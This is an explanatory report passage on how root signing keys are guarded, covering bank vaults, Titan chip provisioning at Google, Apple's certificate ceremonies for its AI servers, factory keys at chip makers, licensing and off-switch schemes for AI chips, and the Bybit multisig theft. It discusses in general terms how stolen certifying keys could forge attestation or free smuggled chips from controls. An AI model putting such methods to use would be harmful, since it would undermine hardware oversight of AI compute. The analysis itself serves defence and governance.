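Records of visits can go missing too. *Estate executor disappointed in search for safety deposit box information*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes an executor who suspected that an unauthorised person had taken valuables from his late aunt's box. The bank searched exhaustively for the signature card he requested but could not find it, so he could not check whether his suspicion was correct. The owner of a root key has even less access to such records, because the bank's customer is the individual holder.

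### Getting a share out in time

Bank opening hours make access slow, and the recovery share holders would have only two or three days to fetch their cards and travel to an emergency ceremony. At Christmas 2025, two public holidays in Germany ran into a weekend, so an ordinary branch would have been closed for four days, and a holder who needed a card on Christmas morning would have missed the ceremony.

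A delay in retrieving recovery shares is usually acceptable, because neither IANA nor a chip maker is likely to need a new root signature within days. If too few holders can attend, IANA's disaster plan is to create a temporary root key instead of restoring the old one. A delay would be much harder to accept for the smartcards used in routine signing, which is one reason to keep them near the HSM.

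Insurance matters less than it may seem. In the United States, government deposit insurance covers money in bank accounts but not the contents of safe deposit boxes. Private insurance can pay for a lost smartcard and perhaps for flights to a new ceremony, but it can't restore the key itself if that is lost.

### Choosing between the locations

The main alternatives to a bank are an ordinary safe in the key owner's offices, a guarded facility like IANA's, and the holder's home. The comparisons in the table are judgements about typical setups, so a good home safe may well be better than a neglected vault.

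| Location | Burglary | Insiders | Legal seizure | Speed of access | Evidence of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank box | Strong vault, but thieves may have a whole weekend | Owner's staff have no access; bank staff can drill it | A warrant can open one box; a raid may open them all | Opening hours only; possibly months after a death | Bank's records, if accurate, and the holder's sealed bag |
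| Owner's office safe | Depends on the safe and the alarm | Weak if one person can open it | One search can take everything | Minutes | Sealed bag, and records that staff may control |
| Guarded HSM facility | Best, with several barriers and a quick response | Strong if entry takes several people | One search can take everything on the site | Hours to days, to assemble the people | Best, with cameras, entry logs and outside witnesses |
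| Holder's home | Usually weakest | Owner's staff have no access; family and visitors may | A search of one home finds one share | Minutes if the holder is there | Usually only the sealed bag |

A working HSM belongs in the guarded facility because a burglar or dishonest employee would need only that device and its credentials. Such a facility is expensive, so building one for each of five shares would make little sense. The shares can be kept in less secure places because a thief would have to steal several of them before the owner noticed and replaced the set.

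Storing the shares in different kinds of places also helps. If all the holders use banks, a long public holiday delays them all. If they all use their homes, a thief with a list of their names knows where to look. IANA publishes the names of its volunteers, so an attacker can find out who holds the shares, but not which bank each one uses.

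## How Google, Apple and the chip makers handle their root keys

A chip maker has to certify every chip it sells, but a root key in a safe can sign only when several people take it out. At one minute per chip, certifying a million chips would take them almost two years of round-the-clock work.

One solution is to put another signing key in the factory, where it can sign all day but is easier to steal. Google uses a version of this for its Titan security chips. The other solution is to collect thousands of requests and sign them all at the next ceremony, so new hardware has to wait. Apple does this for its AI servers.

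Either way, the signer has to recognise a genuine chip before that chip has a certificate. An attacker who slips a counterfeit onto the production line, or a false request into the batch, can get a valid signature without access to the root key. Many of the precautions that Google and Apple describe are meant to prevent this.

### How a Titan chip gets its identity

Titan is a security chip that Google puts in its servers and network equipment. It can protect a server's main processor or an AI accelerator. When the server starts, Titan keeps the processor from running until the chip has checked the signature on the start-up firmware.

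An outside contractor assembles and tests Google's Titan chips, so Google has to give them their identities in the contractor's factory. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, describes the secure room where this happens, which has a camera in every corner and nobody inside. The door has a badge reader, and staff are supposed to open it only in an emergency. Chips enter through an enclosure in one wall, and a machine presses each one onto a bed of electrical contacts.

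Each machine contains a *Scribe*, a Titan chip that sets up new Titan chips. The Scribe sends each new chip a setup program, and the chip checks the program's signature with a public key in its read-only memory. Someone who tampered with the Scribe therefore couldn't use it to run their own program on the new chips.

The new chip then generates a random secret, which the Scribe never receives, and burns it into its fuses. The chip derives all its later keys from this secret. It calculates a public key from the secret and puts it in a record called a *personalization manifest*. It authenticates the record with a *class key* that Google built into the circuit design. The Scribe then signs the record with its own key, and Google stores it in a database.

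The class key is evidence that a chip is a real Titan. But every chip of the same design probably contains the same key, so someone who extracted it from one chip could write convincing records for fakes. The Scribe's signature protects against this, because only chips that pass through the guarded room receive it.

When Google adds a server to its network, its systems look up the Titan chip's public key in the database. A counterfeit chip with an invented key would have no record there. A database is enough for Google because it normally checks its own servers. NVIDIA's customers check GPUs themselves, so they need certificates they can verify without access to NVIDIA's internal records.

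### Stealing a Scribe

The Scribe's signing key is more exposed than a root key because it is used all day in a contractor's building. To protect it, Google covers the Scribe in epoxy with unique markings that would show tampering. The Scribe also keeps the key only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugged a Scribe and took it would not get the key.

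Every time a Scribe starts up, it fetches an encrypted copy of its key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt the copy. A thief who stole a Scribe would need the service to send the copy again, and Google could refuse once it noticed the loss. The thief might get around this by keeping the Scribe powered during the theft or intercepting the encrypted copy beforehand, but either would be much harder than unplugging the Scribe in a room with four cameras.

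People have to be present only when a new Scribe enters service. Google registers the Scribe's key at an in-person ceremony, where a quorum sets up the encrypted copy offline. After that, the Scribe can sign chips without the quorum present.

Giving each Scribe its own key also limits the damage if a Scribe is compromised, because Google could identify every record it had signed. Google might still be unable to tell the false records from the true ones, and would then have to distrust some genuine chips as well.

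### Titan's firmware-signing key

Google keeps the key that signs Titan's own firmware in an offline HSM under quorum control. This is much easier than keeping a certifying key offline, because a certifying key has to sign a separate identity record for each chip. Many chips can run the same signed firmware, so Google needs the firmware key only once per release.

A thief with this key could sign firmware that made Titan approve any start-up software. They would still have to install the firmware on Google's servers, but the chip's read-only code would accept it.

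Google Cloud does not give the size of either quorum, the holders' jobs or the location of the HSM. Its account is good evidence that Google has these controls, but outsiders can't use it to judge how many employees would have to collude.

### Apple's checks on each server

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request to particular servers, called *nodes*, and uses only nodes with a valid certificate.

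Someone who stole Apple's certifying key could certify a computer of their own, but they would also need Apple's load balancer to offer it to users. A single counterfeit node would then receive only a small share of the requests. The thief couldn't choose which users' requests it received, because requests don't identify the user to the load balancer.

According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 announcement of the service, staff at the factory inventory each server's components and photograph them at high resolution. They then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering. When the server arrives at the data centre, staff check it extensively again before it can get a certificate. They could compare it with the photographs to look for parts added on the way.

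Several Apple teams cross-check data from independent sources. For example, if the factory's list of servers and the data centre's delivery records are in separate systems, an insider would have to alter both to add a counterfeit server. An observer not affiliated with Apple also monitors the process.

The resulting certificate covers keys derived from a secret in the node's *Secure Enclave*, a security processor inside Apple's chips. Apple says nobody can copy or extract the keys that decrypt users' requests.

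### Thousands of servers in one ceremony

Apple describes the signing in more detail in a June 2026 control report, which also includes an opinion from the accounting firm EY. After a node passes its checks, staff create a signing request for an offline certificate authority. A single signing ceremony may cover thousands of nodes.

Apple wrote a software toolkit to check the servers during a ceremony because nobody could check thousands of them by hand. The participants first confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit. It must then run five checks on every node, and a node that fails any of them gets no certificate. The toolkit also collects the hashes of each node's running software and compares them with approved values in a public log. Users' devices check the same log before they send a request.

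The toolkit makes the ceremony practical, but participants see only what the software shows them. A corrupted toolkit could pass a counterfeit even if everyone followed the script. To guard against this, Apple's staff can run one check on one node, print the web addresses that the toolkit queries, and use them to repeat the check without the toolkit.

Spot checks like these are more likely to catch widespread fraud than a single fake. If staff repeated the checks by hand on 100 of 2,000 nodes, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad node if there were 20, but only a 5% chance if there were one.

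Apple's certificate authority can issue certificates only with a quorum drawn from three separate Apple teams. This makes it harder for one department to certify a false node, but all the quorum's members still work for Apple. Apple says an outside observer monitors the process. Because the observer is not part of the quorum, they can probably report a violation but not prevent one.

At each ceremony, the participants also confirm that the offline HSMs have issued no certificates since the previous ceremony. This would be simple if each HSM numbered its signatures. If one ceremony ended at signature 41,200, the next should begin at 41,201, and a higher number would mean somebody had used the HSM in between.

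This check is similar to the tamper-evident bags around IANA's HSMs, but it shows whether somebody used the device rather than whether they took it out, so it can reveal misuse even by somebody who had a legitimate reason to be in the room. However, Apple would discover the misuse only at the next ceremony, when somebody might already have used the false certificate. The check also can't detect a certificate that a thief made with a copy of the key, because the HSM would have no record of it.

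### What EY examined

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. An earlier report, Apple (2025), covers the year to 31 July 2025 and contains the same commitments about the quorum and the offline HSMs. Together, the two reports cover 21 consecutive months.

EY tested the controls, so its opinion is stronger evidence than a company's announcement. But the opinion offers "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty, and the public report omits the results of individual tests. Anyone can watch IANA's administrator and check for skipped steps, while Apple's users have to rely on EY to catch them.

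EY also did not examine physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, the three companies that house some of Apple's servers. Apple reviews their audit reports each year instead. This exclusion matters more for the nodes than for the certifying key, because Apple says its certificate authority facilities are inside data centres that it owns and runs. The offline HSMs are probably there too, which would make Apple's arrangement much closer to IANA's guarded buildings than to a bank vault.

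### Running on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google Cloud. Apple had worked with Google on a new generation of AI models, using the technology behind Gemini, and wanted NVIDIA GPUs for its most demanding tasks. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google, lists the hardware as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX (Intel's system for confidential virtual machines) and Google's Titan chip.

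Apple designed the chips in its original nodes and could track each server from the factory. On Google Cloud, Apple still decides which software its users' devices will trust, but depends on three other companies to identify the hardware. It has added two safeguards, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

The first is a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. Apple can add entries, but nobody can remove or change one without leaving evidence. This helps if someone steals a certifying key, because a fake chip would have a valid certificate but no entry in the ledger. The thief might reuse a listed chip's serial number, so the ledger would protect users better if it also recorded each chip's public key.

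Apple's other safeguard applies to any component that could leak users' data if compromised. Attestation of that component's software must trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent companies. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

### How a second root limits a theft

Requiring reports from two companies does not by itself protect against the theft of one company's key. The rented server described earlier had to supply reports from both AMD and NVIDIA hardware, but each company's root key authenticated a different component, so an attacker could defeat the protection by stealing either key.

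Apple instead requires two roots to support the evidence about the same component. A thief with Intel's certifying key could use a laptop to forge a processor's report. But the verifier also expects evidence about the software on that processor's machine, and this evidence must lead back to a different company, perhaps through Google's Titan. The thief can't produce it with Intel's key. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* interprets the rule the same way, concluding that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google could not break the verification.

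If each company's key had a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance that both were stolen would be 1 in 10,000. That would be a large improvement for a verifier that can't influence how either company stores its key.

The improvement depends on both reports coming from the same machine. Otherwise, the thief could combine the forged Intel report with a real Titan report from an honest server. The verifier could prevent this by requiring both reports to contain the same temporary public key and encrypting the data to that key. The honest server's Titan should not sign a report containing the thief's key. A ledger recording which chips belong to the same server would also help.

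A second root can also limit the damage from a stolen firmware-signing key. Titan sits between the processor and the memory chip that stores the start-up firmware. It reads every byte and blocks the processor's access until it has verified a signature. If thieves signed altered firmware with a stolen Intel key, the Intel processor might accept it, but Titan should reject it because the thieves would lack the key for the signature Titan checks. Google Cloud presents this as a backup in case a processor's own check on its microcode is flawed.

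The companies' independence is harder to judge. Google makes Titan and runs the data centre, so a group of corrupt Google employees might both control one of the roots and have access to the machines. Users would then depend on the roots at Intel and NVIDIA.

Relying on a single verifier can also undo the separation. Intel (2026) offers a convenient service that checks a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU in one procedure. A customer who relied only on its result would be trusting Intel to judge NVIDIA's evidence, and an intruder who took over the service could approve both the virtual machine and the GPU.

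Legal orders raise a similar difficulty. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple had not received. An order that forced Google to misuse its Titan keys would affect only one root, but Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so the US government could try to compel more than one of them.

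### NVIDIA's factory keys

Intermediate keys at the factories sign the certificates for NVIDIA's switch trays, so the root key can stay elsewhere. NVIDIA says the "ISS ORCA service" keeps the root key but doesn't explain what that is. The word "service" could mean either a system that staff can reach over a network or a department that looks after an offline vault.

The structure limits what a thief could do with a key stolen from a factory. NVIDIA has published certificates for a newer line of switch trays, which has its own second-level key and several numbered keys below it. Someone who stole a numbered key could certify counterfeit trays until NVIDIA revoked the key, but they couldn't certify a new factory, and NVIDIA would not have to replace its root key.

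Customers who doubt NVIDIA's custody of its root key can't substitute their own. NVIDIA gives the separate security chips in these systems certificates that lead back to its own root, and it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. Buyers who want to know how that root is protected could start with the certificate policies on NVIDIA's device-identity site, since certificate authorities normally use such policies to set out who can activate a key and how they store copies.

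### What is known about AMD and Intel

AMD solves the problem of scale by signing on demand through the certificate service described earlier. The service needs an intermediate key that is always available, but the root key can stay offline, which is how the library documentation cited earlier describes it. That description does not cover how many people can use the root key, where AMD keeps it or whether any outsider observes its use.

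The location of Intel's public keys is better documented than the custody of its private keys. Intel wrote its guide to GPU attestation for customers who need to verify a report, so the guide covers the architecture, the software and example results, but not who could use Intel's root key.

Google has said publicly that its Titan firmware key is offline and under quorum control. The NVIDIA, AMD and Intel documents discussed here are about attestation, and a company might protect its firmware-signing keys quite differently from its attestation keys. It is reasonable to suppose that all three companies use HSMs and require several people to activate a root key, because certificate authorities have done so for years, but for firmware-signing keys this is only an inference.

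### OpenTitan's instructions for factories and signing rooms

OpenTitan, which Google began with several partners, is an open-source design for a chip much like Titan. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first version, made by the chip company Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks. Google expected to start using it in its data centres later that year.

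OpenTitan's public *Device Provisioning* document describes how the designers intended manufacturers to handle the keys. It assumes that neither the factory that makes the silicon nor the contractor that tests it can be trusted with secrets. Besides the chip itself, only a locked-down server on the factory floor, with an HSM attached, may hold them. This server receives its own secrets, encrypted, from a cloud service, then signs the chips' certificates with intermediate keys.

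The manufacturer can have the server generate each chip's secrets and send them to the chip in encrypted form, or have the chip generate its own, as Titan does. The second method is safer if someone has compromised the server, because the server never has the secrets to copy. With either method, a compromised server might still certify counterfeits.

The server and the chip share an authentication key, which the server uses to recognise a genuine chip before the chip has a certificate. This method depends on the silicon factory and the testing contractor not colluding to attack it, although the designers considered some defences in case they did. Keeping the root key in a distant safe would not prevent such an attack, because the server would be signing certificates for counterfeit chips with a valid intermediate key.

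OpenTitan's *Signing Guide* describes a process for signing firmware that resembles IANA's ceremonies. Developers calculate the hash of each firmware file and take the hashes to a secure facility, where staff sign them in a ceremony. The developers then attach the signatures to the files. The large files never have to enter the signing room, but a hash doesn't show what the firmware does, so somebody has to check before the ceremony that each hash belongs to the right file.

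OpenTitan requires production keys to stay inside the HSM, so the people who approve production firmware can't copy them. The project's signing tool, a small program that runs in the offline environment, leaves the quorum to the HSM manufacturer's software because the standard HSM interface doesn't handle quorums well. OpenTitan's specification therefore doesn't set how many people must approve a signature.

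Keys for test and development chips get lighter protection. Developers can keep them on small personal devices, which is practical when they sign new software many times a day. To avoid a repeat of AMI's leaked test key, OpenTitan gives every key a type that its read-only code checks. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* specifies that a test key works only on chips that are still in testing or have come back for analysis, so a thief couldn't use it on a chip in normal service.

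Under the same specification, each chip can hold four conventional public keys and four designed to resist quantum computers. One of each is for testing, which leaves up to three of each for normal use. A company that used all three could keep the matching private keys in different places, so that if one were stolen, it would still have another that its chips accept.

### What the Caliptra label covers

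Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that manufacturers build into larger chips, such as the kinds of data-centre CPUs and GPUs that run AI. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and make its main technical decisions, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*.

During manufacturing, a Caliptra chip generates a certificate request that includes a code. The factory's HSM checks the code and, if it is correct, signs the certificate. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends putting this HSM on an isolated manufacturing network. That keeps out an intruder who has only reached the company's office computers, but the signing key is not offline, because other machines in the factory can still send requests to the HSM. To keep the root key offline, a manufacturer would need to store it elsewhere and use it to certify the factory's key.

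CHIPS Alliance says that a company can ignore everything in the guide and still use the Caliptra trademark, and that the guide doesn't cover securing the factory's signing equipment. Independent reviewers have audited Caliptra's circuit design and firmware. The buyer of a Caliptra-branded GPU can therefore look up how the chip checks signatures, but has to ask the manufacturer who holds the signing key.

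## Keys that must sign often or serve parties who distrust each other

A safe works for a key that signs a few times a year, but it is impractical for one that must be used all day to answer requests from machines. It also does little to reassure people who distrust the key's owner more than they fear thieves. Proposals to control AI chips after their sale face both problems.

### Chips that need permission to run

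In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes AI chips that switch themselves off unless someone keeps authorising them, so that stolen or smuggled chips would soon become useless. Permission would expire automatically because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*, scattered among its ordinary circuits. A block controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and keeps a count of how many more operations it will allow. To top up the count, the block generates a nonce, the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, and the authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuitry. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks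 while leaving the neighbouring circuits intact. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors.

The large number of blocks makes the chip hard to tamper with, but it also means more signatures are needed. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Over five years, the total is 3.65 trillion. Petrie gives 36 trillion, about ten times what his assumptions give, but the error doesn't weaken his argument, which uses the total to show that a new 128-bit nonce will almost never match one from an earlier licence. With the corrected total, the chance of a match is even smaller, about 1 in 10²⁶.

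The authoriser could reduce the load by hashing many nonces together and signing only the result. Even then, the key could not stay in a safe, because the counts go back to zero whenever a chip loses power, and the owner of a restarted server can't wait days for a signing ceremony. If a power cut restarted 100,000 chips at once, they would need 100 million licences, more than an hour of the service's normal output.

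### What a thief of the licensing key gains

The licensing key therefore has to be on a connected computer. In Petrie's main design, the chips store the matching public key directly, with no root key above it, so a thief who copied the private key could license those chips for as long as they lasted. The thief couldn't switch off anyone else's chips, since a signature only grants permission, but smuggled chips would run as if they had no off-switch.

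Petrie suggests keeping the key in HSMs, requiring several independent parties to cooperate, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of 100,000 chips, one stolen key would free a tenth of the chips.

An intruder who could use the HSM but not copy the key would gain much less. The blocks choose their nonces at random, so the intruder couldn't stockpile licences, and the chips would stop about half a day after the owner regained control. This assumes each licence adds a fixed, modest amount to the count. If a licence could add any amount, a single one might keep a block running until the next power cut.

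The designer could add a root key, kept in a safe, that certifies the licensing key. Each block would then check two signatures, and the root key could certify a replacement if the licensing key were stolen. But the chip's owner would have to load the revocation notice onto the chip, and a smuggler would keep using the old certificate. Certificates that expire would help only if the chip had a trustworthy clock, and Petrie's blocks count operations rather than time. With such a clock and certificates valid for 30 days, a thief could use the stolen key for about a month.

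Losing the key would be worse than losing an ordinary firmware-signing key, because without fresh licences all the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. He also suggests licences that last for days, so that operators would have time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in by hand. But longer licences give a thief more time to use a stolen chip.

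### A certificate authority that shows its work

Witnesses can't follow 23,000 signatures a second, so outsiders need another way to find out what a busy key has signed. Ryan Hurst, who consulted for DigiNotar in the 1990s and later worked at Google, proposed one in a May 2026 post on his blog Unmitigated Risk, *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* (a CA is a certificate authority).

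Hurst recalls that the certificate authority DigiNotar used a data centre still ringed with concrete anti-tank obstacles from the Second World War, but the intruder who ruined the company in 2011 came in over the network. Hurst argues that outsiders are much more likely to compromise a certificate authority's keys remotely than to steal them physically. He also has little faith in audits, because the auditors are usually accountants who sample a small part of the evidence supplied by the company that pays them. Between annual audits, the company may change its systems thousands of times.

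His alternative is to run the signing software in attested hardware, so that outsiders can check which program made each signature. Hurst's second post, *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises*, describes a version that runs in preproduction on AWS and Google Cloud. This version divides the work between two programs, each in its own protected environment. The *registration authority* determines whether an applicant is entitled to a certificate. The *signing oracle* rechecks whatever evidence it can and then requests a signature from an HSM or similar custodian. The custodian signs only if the oracle's measurement matches a published one, so an operator who installed an altered program would get no signatures.

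Each certificate comes with a bundle of evidence that includes the registration authority's decision, a hash of the policy it applied, and proof that the certificate authority recorded the certificate in a public log. The oracle also makes a fresh attestation for every signature, because one made only at start-up would not show that the right program was still running when it signed something hours later. The programs in Hurst's proposal are public and reproducible, like the CalyxOS disc image, so outsiders can check the hash in the bundle.

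A licensing service for AI chips could use the same design to show that it had refused every chip on a list of stolen ones. At 23,000 licences a second, it would probably have to attest to them in batches. Hurst acknowledges that the oracle can catch a false claim only if it can check the claim itself, and the licensing service would share this weakness. His current version relies on the registration authority to report who controls a website, so an intruder at the authority could still obtain false certificates. Similarly, a licensing service that relied on someone else to report a chip's location could issue licences based on false reports.

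### The makers' keys underneath

Someone who checks a bundle still has to trust the hardware behind it. In Hurst's example, an employee receives a certificate for a new smartcard, and the evidence leads back to root keys at the manufacturers of the card, the processor and the HSM.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this the hardest part of such systems to accept. Hurst uses a TEE, or trusted execution environment. Anyone with a certifying key can forge reports, so she concludes that the manufacturers' custody of their keys matters as much as anything else in the system.

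The theft of a processor maker's root key could even expose the certificate authority's key. In some of Hurst's set-ups, the custodian encrypts the certificate authority's key so that only an approved oracle can use it. A thief with the processor maker's root key could use a laptop to forge a report that appears to come from an approved oracle, and the custodian might then give the laptop access to the certificate authority's key.

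This is a good reply to anyone who thinks attestation makes ceremonies unnecessary, but it doesn't refute Hurst's proposal, which keeps the HSMs and auditors. A small certificate authority may well benefit from depending on a chip maker that guards its root key better than the authority could guard its own. But the chip maker can't protect its own root key this way. A report from an AMD processor is no evidence that AMD's root key is safe, because anyone with a copy of the key could have forged the report. AMD and Intel could run their certificate authorities on each other's hardware, but each would then depend on the other. Requiring evidence from two makers, as Apple does, makes stealing one key less useful, but both makers still have to store a root key somewhere.

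### When the owner is the threat

If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the *guarantee processor*. This processor could confirm facts such as how much computation went into a model without revealing the model, and could block computations that broke the rules.

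The guarantee processor would follow its firmware, and normally one company decides which firmware a chip will accept. If that company were NVIDIA, it could sign a version that falsely reported compliance in American data centres, or one that shut down Chinese data centres. The US government might order it to do either. Storing the signing key in a safe with several locks would not reassure China, because an American company would hold the keys to every lock. Two AI companies that made a similar agreement would have the same problem if one of them had designed the chips.

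The designer already has much of this power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say it may be possible to change the firmware on existing AI chips to require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems facing any checks built into chips. Gloria Z thinks states would probably refuse to rely only on manufacturers from one country.

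### Updates that several states must sign

Petrie and Aarne's solution is for the guarantee processor to hold a list of public keys and accept new firmware only if enough of the keys' owners have signed it. This is the separate-signatures approach described earlier, with states in place of employees. Each state could keep its key in its own safe, under its own quorum.

The threshold determines who can impose rules and who can block them. With five states and a threshold of four, any four can impose an update on the fifth, and any two can block an update. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within an agreed range.

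The same process can revoke a key, because an update can change the list of signers. If a thief copied one state's key, four states could sign an update that replaced it. Until then, the thief would need three more keys to approve anything. If the state had lost its key instead, the other four would all have to agree on the replacement. A rule requiring all five signatures would prevent any state from being outvoted, but then one lost key would make every future update impossible, including one to replace the lost key.

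A state might also refuse to sign for its own advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the report on treaties in the same series, considers a state that secretly finds a flaw that lets it escape the rules on many devices. If the fix required that state's signature, it could refuse to sign and remain the only country free of the restrictions. This is a strong argument against giving every state a veto over security fixes.

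Owners also have to install the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. This would need far fewer signatures than Petrie's off-switch, because every chip could use the same signed file. Each state could take its key out of a safe four times a year, about as often as IANA does. However, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that specify the oldest firmware version a chip may run. Shorter licences would bring new rules into force sooner but would require the signers to sign more often.

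A state can prove that it signed an update by producing the signature, but even with safes and quorums, it can't easily prove that it never signed another one in secret. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. Apple does a simple version of this when it checks that its HSMs have issued nothing between ceremonies, but rival states would also need a way to verify the HSMs themselves.

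### Designs that both sides can inspect

A rule requiring four signatures gives no protection if the chip secretly accepts just one. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that each side could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree. That would protect against one dishonest manufacturer, but not against two that colluded.

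The parties would also need to share control over the keys that identify genuine devices. If a single company certified the devices, it could certify fake guarantee processors that reported perfect behaviour, even if several states had to approve the firmware. Inspectors from each side could certify every device at the factory, and verifiers could require both certificates. Petrie and colleagues don't specify such a scheme, but they say all the parties must be satisfied with the security of the supply chain.

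Much of this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues write that researchers still have to develop well-tested, open-source hardware for secure boot, among other things. OpenTitan and Caliptra are a start, but as Gloria Z points out, outsiders still can't see much of how a factory turns a design into a chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, from the time the manufacturer began work, guarantee processors built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in the most advanced AI development.

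### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA opposes off-switches of any kind. In August 2025, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by the company's David Reber, argued that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. Reber compared them to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government access through *key escrow*, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Reber says the existence of a government backdoor undermined users' confidence.

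Escrowed keys and licensing keys are only partly comparable, because an escrowed key lets its holder read private messages, while a licensing key lets its holder decide whether a chip may run. But the argument about a single point of failure applies fully to Petrie's design, in which destroying one set of keys could disable a million chips. To reduce that risk, Petrie proposes spreading both the backups and the authority to sign, though this creates more places to guard.

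NVIDIA's argument also applies to its existing firmware-signing key. Somebody who stole that key could probably write firmware that disabled NVIDIA's GPUs, so customers already depend on a key they don't control. An off-switch would add a second such key, which would have to stay online.

Critics of NVIDIA's position reply that Congress has mostly been discussing location checks, which need no off-switch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says this could locate a chip to within about 50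 miles using only a software update. It argues that the software would not be a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden access and the chip's owner would control this software and could see what it did.

That answer is convincing for location checks, but it doesn't support off-switches. Location checks also depend on the keys that identify chips. A smuggler with NVIDIA's certifying key could set up a computer in Malaysia to answer the checks in place of a GPU in China.

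### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is close to becoming law. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed that version.

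The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, but not off-switches, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

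Foster told reporters that he would go further in 2027 by proposing a bill requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. If a million chips each needed a fresh signature once a day, the licensing key would have to sign about 12 times a second. That is about two thousand times less often than in Petrie's design, but still far too often for a key kept in a safe.

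## Attacks that succeed while the root key stays locked away

Safes, quorums and offline HSMs keep people from copying a root key or using it without permission. An attacker who can't reach the key may still persuade its holders to sign the wrong file, take a different key from a chip, or exploit a mistake in how chips check signatures. A government can also order the key's owner to sign.

### Signing what the screen doesn't show

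On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in cold storage, and moving it required signatures from at least three people.

Bybit's staff approved transfers on a web page run by Safe{Wallet}, a widely used service for wallets that need several signatures. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, trace the theft to a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, which the hackers compromised and used to alter the page's code. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* dates the change to 19 February, two days before the theft. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the code targeted only certain Bybit wallets, so Safe{Wallet}'s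 other customers saw no sign of it.

When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the altered page saved a copy of it and sent a different transaction to be signed. It then put the routine transfer back on the screen with the other transaction's signature attached. Rivas and colleagues infer from this that each remaining signer also saw the routine transfer.

The transaction they actually signed changed the wallet's rules instead of moving money. A wallet like Bybit's is a program on the blockchain, and it stores the address of the code that contains its rules. The signers authorised the wallet to run a small program written by the hackers. Its only working function was called "transfer", like the standard function for sending tokens, but it replaced the stored address with one the hackers had chosen. The wallet then ran the hackers' code, and they emptied it without any more signatures.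 The holders of a root key could make an equally damaging mistake by certifying an attacker's intermediate key, since the attacker could then sign without them.

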